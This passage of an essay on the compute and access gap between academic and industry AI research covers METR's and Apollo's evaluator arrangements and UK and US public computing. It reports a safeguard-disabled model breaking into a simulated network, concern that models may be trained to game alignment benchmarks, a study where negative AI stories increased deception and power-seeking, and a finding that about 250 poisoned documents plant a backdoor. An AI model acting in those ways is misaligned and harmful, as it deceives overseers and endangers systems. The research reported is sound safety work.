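There is some evidence that outsiders can work without frontier-scale computing. Gelles and colleagues cite several groups that reproduced industry's work with less money or smaller models. In 2021, Peter Izsak, Moshe Berchansky and Omer Levy described how to train BERT on an academic budget. A year later, Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and discovered new things about how it learns. The AlphaFold2 case is more useful here because rebuilding the system let outsiders watch the training, which they can't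 do with finished weights.

However, Gelles and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, on the large generative models that now dominate the field, as an example of work with a particularly high computational barrier to entry. Reproductions also come after the original, sometimes years later, so researchers can't use them to warn anyone before a release. Small studies can also be hard to publish. One survey respondent complained that reviewers reject papers for limited experiments "which were in fact limited because of a lack of compute".

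Both sides seem to be right about different kinds of work. Researchers can do a lot of interpretability on a model that fits on one server, but they have to use the newest model to learn what it can do. The 2026 count of conference papers loosely fits this division, with far more safety papers on interpretability than on tests for dangerous abilities.

### Outsiders with permission to look inside

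Most of the people who get closest to the newest models don't work at universities. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and read internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

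Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got permission to try them.

METR's most revealing resource was the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, according to Brinsa. In the private version, the company was less sure and thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

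The exact number mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. A university without access to the private report could not have found this out, even with ten thousand GPUs.

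However, outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

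Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues more generally that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. That is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, but it leaves the public to decide how far to trust METR.

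METR's record offers some reassurance that its close access to Anthropic hasn't made it unwilling to criticise the company. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the evaluators thought that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

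The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, so its test results don't reflect how the public version behaves, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

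The quickest run in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) used an estimated $50 of compute. That figure covers only the cost of running the model, not the cost of the experts who built the network. Still, almost any university department could afford $50, but it would need OpenAI's agreement to run the same test on a model without safeguards.

OpenAI has begun to give more outsiders access. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Depending on the project, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), most of which are missing from an open-weight release. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI will supply the compute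 for their tests, so Apollo won't need its own cluster.

The terms also give OpenAI a good deal of control. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run OpenAI has selected.

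Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of the evaluators the two companies have named is a university. Small specialist groups may well be better at this work than most academics, and companies can more easily share secrets with a few trusted teams than with a whole field. But the companies choose the teams, and other researchers can't repeat the teams' work.

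Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, values outside auditors but argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field is not yet ready to rely on auditing. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden.

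If she is right, universities can do important work without the newest model. They can develop methods on open-weight models, publish everything and let rivals look for mistakes. Evaluators with private access could then apply methods that others had already tested. This would work only as far as results on open-weight models carry over to closed ones, and somebody with access would have to check that.

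Access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the companies. *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies, including AI, "at a whim" because the country lacks its own capabilities. The committee pointed to recent American restrictions and called for an overarching plan to make Britain less dependent on foreign companies and governments. The AI Security Institute faces the same risk, because it can test OpenAI's best models only while OpenAI cooperates and the American government allows it.

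## How the gap has changed since 2023: models, people and public computing

Most of Ahmed's figures end in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT came out. There are newer figures for models, people and compute, but most of them measure something slightly different from his, so an apparent change may only reflect the different definitions.

### Models

Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities alone produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and two came from elsewhere. Industry's share was nearly 90% in 2024, so the increase is equivalent to about two of the 95 models.

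The data come from Epoch AI, so the Stanford and Epoch figures that people quote are the same figure and can't confirm each other. Epoch's researchers choose by hand models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or were widely cited, and they keep adding older ones. Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from February 2026, when a university's model from late 2025 would have had only a few months to attract citations. Academia's count of one may therefore rise a little.

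Ahmed's 96% and Epoch's 91.6% cover different sets of models, so the lower figure doesn't show that industry has lost ground. Ahmed counted only the ten biggest models of each year, while Epoch's list can also include small models with a clever design. Suppose that all ten of the biggest models in 2025 came from companies, along with 77 of the other 85 on Epoch's list. Ahmed's method would then give 100% for that year, and Epoch's would give 91.6%.

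Ahmed's series has become very hard to continue because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but that may only be because the largest models are now missing from the data. Epoch instead estimates training compute from a company's hardware or from a model's design and training data. When it can't do either, it infers compute from benchmark scores. These benchmark-based estimates can't be used to test whether more compute produces better scores, because Epoch assumes that it does when making them.

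Developers have become more secretive about their models. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any training code. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without training code, and only four with open-source training code. For 45 of the 95, the main form of access was an API, which lets outsiders send a model questions but not look inside it.

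Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from Ai2, matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Ai2 did this largely by choosing and cleaning its training data carefully. The result is encouraging for smaller groups because it suggests that a well-run group outside industry doesn't have to be as far behind as Ahmed's size ratios imply, although OLMo is not a frontier model.

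### Papers

Academics still write most AI papers. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) examined about 127,000 papers from the AI category of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the papers by the authors' employers, relying on email addresses where the affiliations were unclear. The model classified 93 of 100 test papers correctly.

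It couldn't classify about a third of the papers, so the two researchers checked 50 of these from each year by hand and assumed the rest had the same mix. The shares below are based on their adjusted counts.

| Year | Papers | Academic only | Company only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,519 | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022 | 14,804 | 65% | 9% | 27% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 68% | 7% | 25% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
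| 2025 | 44,832 | 64% | 9% | 28% |

About 36% of the preprints had a company author in both 2021 and 2025. Ahmed's team found a similar share, 38%, for 2020, but counted only papers at leading conferences, where companies are more active. The trend is therefore more useful than the level, and industry's share rose for two decades in Ahmed's data but has since been roughly flat among preprints.

A small change could have gone undetected. With only 50 hand-checked papers a year, the estimated make-up of the unclassified group could easily be off by 13 percentage points. That group was 37% of the 2025 total, so that year's academic share could be about five points higher or lower. The 2023 bump may have appeared only because that year's sample happened to include many academics.

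Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether academics and company researchers write together more than they used to. They compared the actual share of joint papers with the share one would expect if authors teamed up at random. If a fraction $p$ of authors are academics and the rest work for companies, a paper with $k$ random authors is a joint one with probability

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With a hypothetical $p$ of 75% and five authors per paper, about 76% of papers would be expected to be joint. If only 25% were, the ratio of actual to expected joint papers would be 25/76, or about 0.33. The real ratio was between 0.23 and 0.37 in most months, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after adjusting for unclassified papers, with no sustained rise.

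The two researchers conclude that collaboration between the sectors is "suppressed", which seems too strong. People mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, so almost any two groups of institutions would score well below 1. The lack of a rise in the score is more interesting, because joint papers accounted for most of companies' gains in Ahmed and Wahed's study. If joint work is the main way for academics to use a company's compute, that route has grown only as fast as the field.

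Companies also seem to publish less of the most influential work on their own. In Stanford HAI's list of each year's 100 most-cited AI publications, the number from industry alone fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, so some of its work must be counted in other categories, such as joint papers. Companies may also be withholding more of their best results, which would fit the decline in released training code. If so, academia's larger share of the most-cited papers is poor evidence that it is catching up.

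### People

Recent evidence on people is thinner. Ahmed reported that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020. In the essay *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts, including at their own universities, Texas and Stanford. They argue that as AI companies draw away professors and students, society risks losing the expertise to govern what those companies build.

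Departures among two people's friends aren't enough to establish a rate, and Ahmed's figure covers new graduates, not professors. But his measures don't capture the essay's point that AI agents at OpenAI reportedly do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day a human works, and that the staff use models months ahead of the public ones.

If that is even roughly right, headcount is no longer a good measure of a group's research capacity. If a university lab and a company team each had ten researchers, but only the company team had this much help from agents, the company would get the equivalent of 41 researcher-days of work each day and the university would get ten. The university can also pay for agents, and a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a good scientist's. But compute can now partly substitute for people, so a lab that is short of compute is likely to be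 short of labour too.

Ahmed's team recommended easier immigration for AI specialists, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country. The 89% figure covers both company staff and academics, so it doesn't show which sector lost more.

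### Public computing in the United States

When Ahmed told *Nature* that academics need something like the Frontier supercomputer, he was talking about training models as large as industry's. The main American plan for giving researchers this kind of computing power is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a public programme that also provides data and models. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years.

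The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot had reached more than 400 research teams by the time NSF sought an organisation to run a permanent version, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. Jamison (2026) reports in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* that it had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026.

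That month, NSF announced the operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with a centre at the University of Texas at Austin, for $35 million over five years (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). The operations centre will run the programme's website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* specifies that the money doesn't pay for research or buying infrastructure.

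The award comes to $7 million a year, compared with over $430 million a year in the 2023 plan. The comparison is a little unfair because the plan also covered the computers. In August 2026, NSF separately announced $100 million for regional AI infrastructure hubs. Together, the award and the hub funding come to about 5% of the plan's $2.6 billion.

Researchers in the NAIRR programme also use machines that federal agencies and companies already own, so they get more computing than the new money pays for. More than 25 companies and nonprofits are partners. This makes NAIRR a slightly awkward base for checking companies' products, since a partner could reduce its contribution if it disliked the findings.

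### Public computing in Britain

Britain has spent more on machines. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, an early invitation to researchers, lists 160 Nvidia chips for Isambard-AI. It now has 5,448, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. This is a large improvement on 2023 for British academics who can get time on it.

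In November 2026 the British government published an evaluation of the programme's early period by the consultancy London Economics. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, the evaluation found that researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and most surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. About two-fifths of users said the programme had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity met demand at that stage, unlike on the Canadian platform that Ahmed's team described.

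That now seems to be changing. London Economics saw early signs that capacity was limiting use, partly because a government venture fund also gives start-ups time on the machines. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, written a year after Isambard-AI opened, reports that the machine had around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users, and that every call for applications had drawn more demand than it could meet.

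In a second government report, the consultancy Technopolis estimates that Britain uses 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. According to Salmon, the report also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of current use. Fifteen percent of 33 billion GPU-hours is about 5 billion, roughly a hundred times the 48 million that Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would supply if they ran every hour of the year. The 15% probably describes the survey's respondents, who were disproportionately users of national facilities.

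Even a powerful public machine gives each researcher only a small share of its computing time. The UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science*, a call for projects, offered between 200,000 and one million GPU-hours. A million GPU-hours is about a week on the whole of Isambard-AI. Ahmed's condition was that academics have access to a machine like Frontier, and a week on a smaller one falls far short of that.

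Companies have also been adding chips quickly. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Isambard-AI has about 0.03% of that capacity. Most of the world's AI chips aren't for research, and many run products for customers, but their owners can use them for training instead.

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises over £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource 20 times larger by 2030. That is a lot for academic computing, but Alphabet spent a comparable amount on DeepMind in 2019 alone. A twentyfold increase over five years is growth by a factor of about 1.8 a year. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, and at that rate it would be about 390 times larger after five years. Britain's public share would then shrink to about a twentieth of what it is now, even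 if the government met its target.

Global compute may well not keep growing 3.3 times a year, but that pace would have to fall by nearly half just for Britain to keep its present share. There is already a small sign of this in the international ranking of supercomputers, where Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place and Dawn from 92nd to 117th in the year to November 2026. Academics therefore have more compute than before but have probably lost ground to companies.

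### Safety research on public machines

Ahmed has become more explicit about safety since the *Science* article. In the University of Arkansas profile, he argues that for-profit companies are good at commercialising ideas but "often less inclined to prioritize the safety aspects of innovation", and that safety research may need "alternative stakeholders and incentives". Public computing programmes could be one such alternative, and the early British invitation listed AI safety among the basic research to be supported.

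Two of the ten projects the University of Bristol featured are about AI security. In one, Geodesic Research and the UK's AI Security Institute asked whether stories about dangerous AI teach models to behave badly. They trained language models from scratch and added invented news, research articles and fiction that portrayed AI positively or negatively. Models trained on negative portrayals showed more deception and power-seeking, while those trained on positive ones showed less. Positive portrayals had a strong effect even when they made up just 0.1% of the training data. OpenAI later used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

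In the other, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to find out how many malicious documents an attacker would need to plant a hidden weakness in a model during training. They found that roughly 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although most people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more.

These projects are a good argument for public compute because downloading an open-weight model wouldn't have been enough. To learn what a particular kind of training data does, researchers need to change the data and train the model again, preferably at several sizes. The projects didn't need a frontier model, but they needed far more computing than a typical university lab owns. If bigger models respond to training data in much the same way, as they did in the poisoning study, outsiders can learn important things about them by studying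 smaller ones.

Measuring safety's share of Isambard-AI's time would require a count of GPU-hours. Two of the ten featured projects are on safety, but the university picked the ten to show the range of its users, and the others include work on dairy cows, air pollution and Welsh. Project totals, such as the 414 in the evaluation, aren't enough either, because one project can use many times as much compute as another. A financial forecasting team needed 50,000 GPU-hours, while a company studying dementia got a million.
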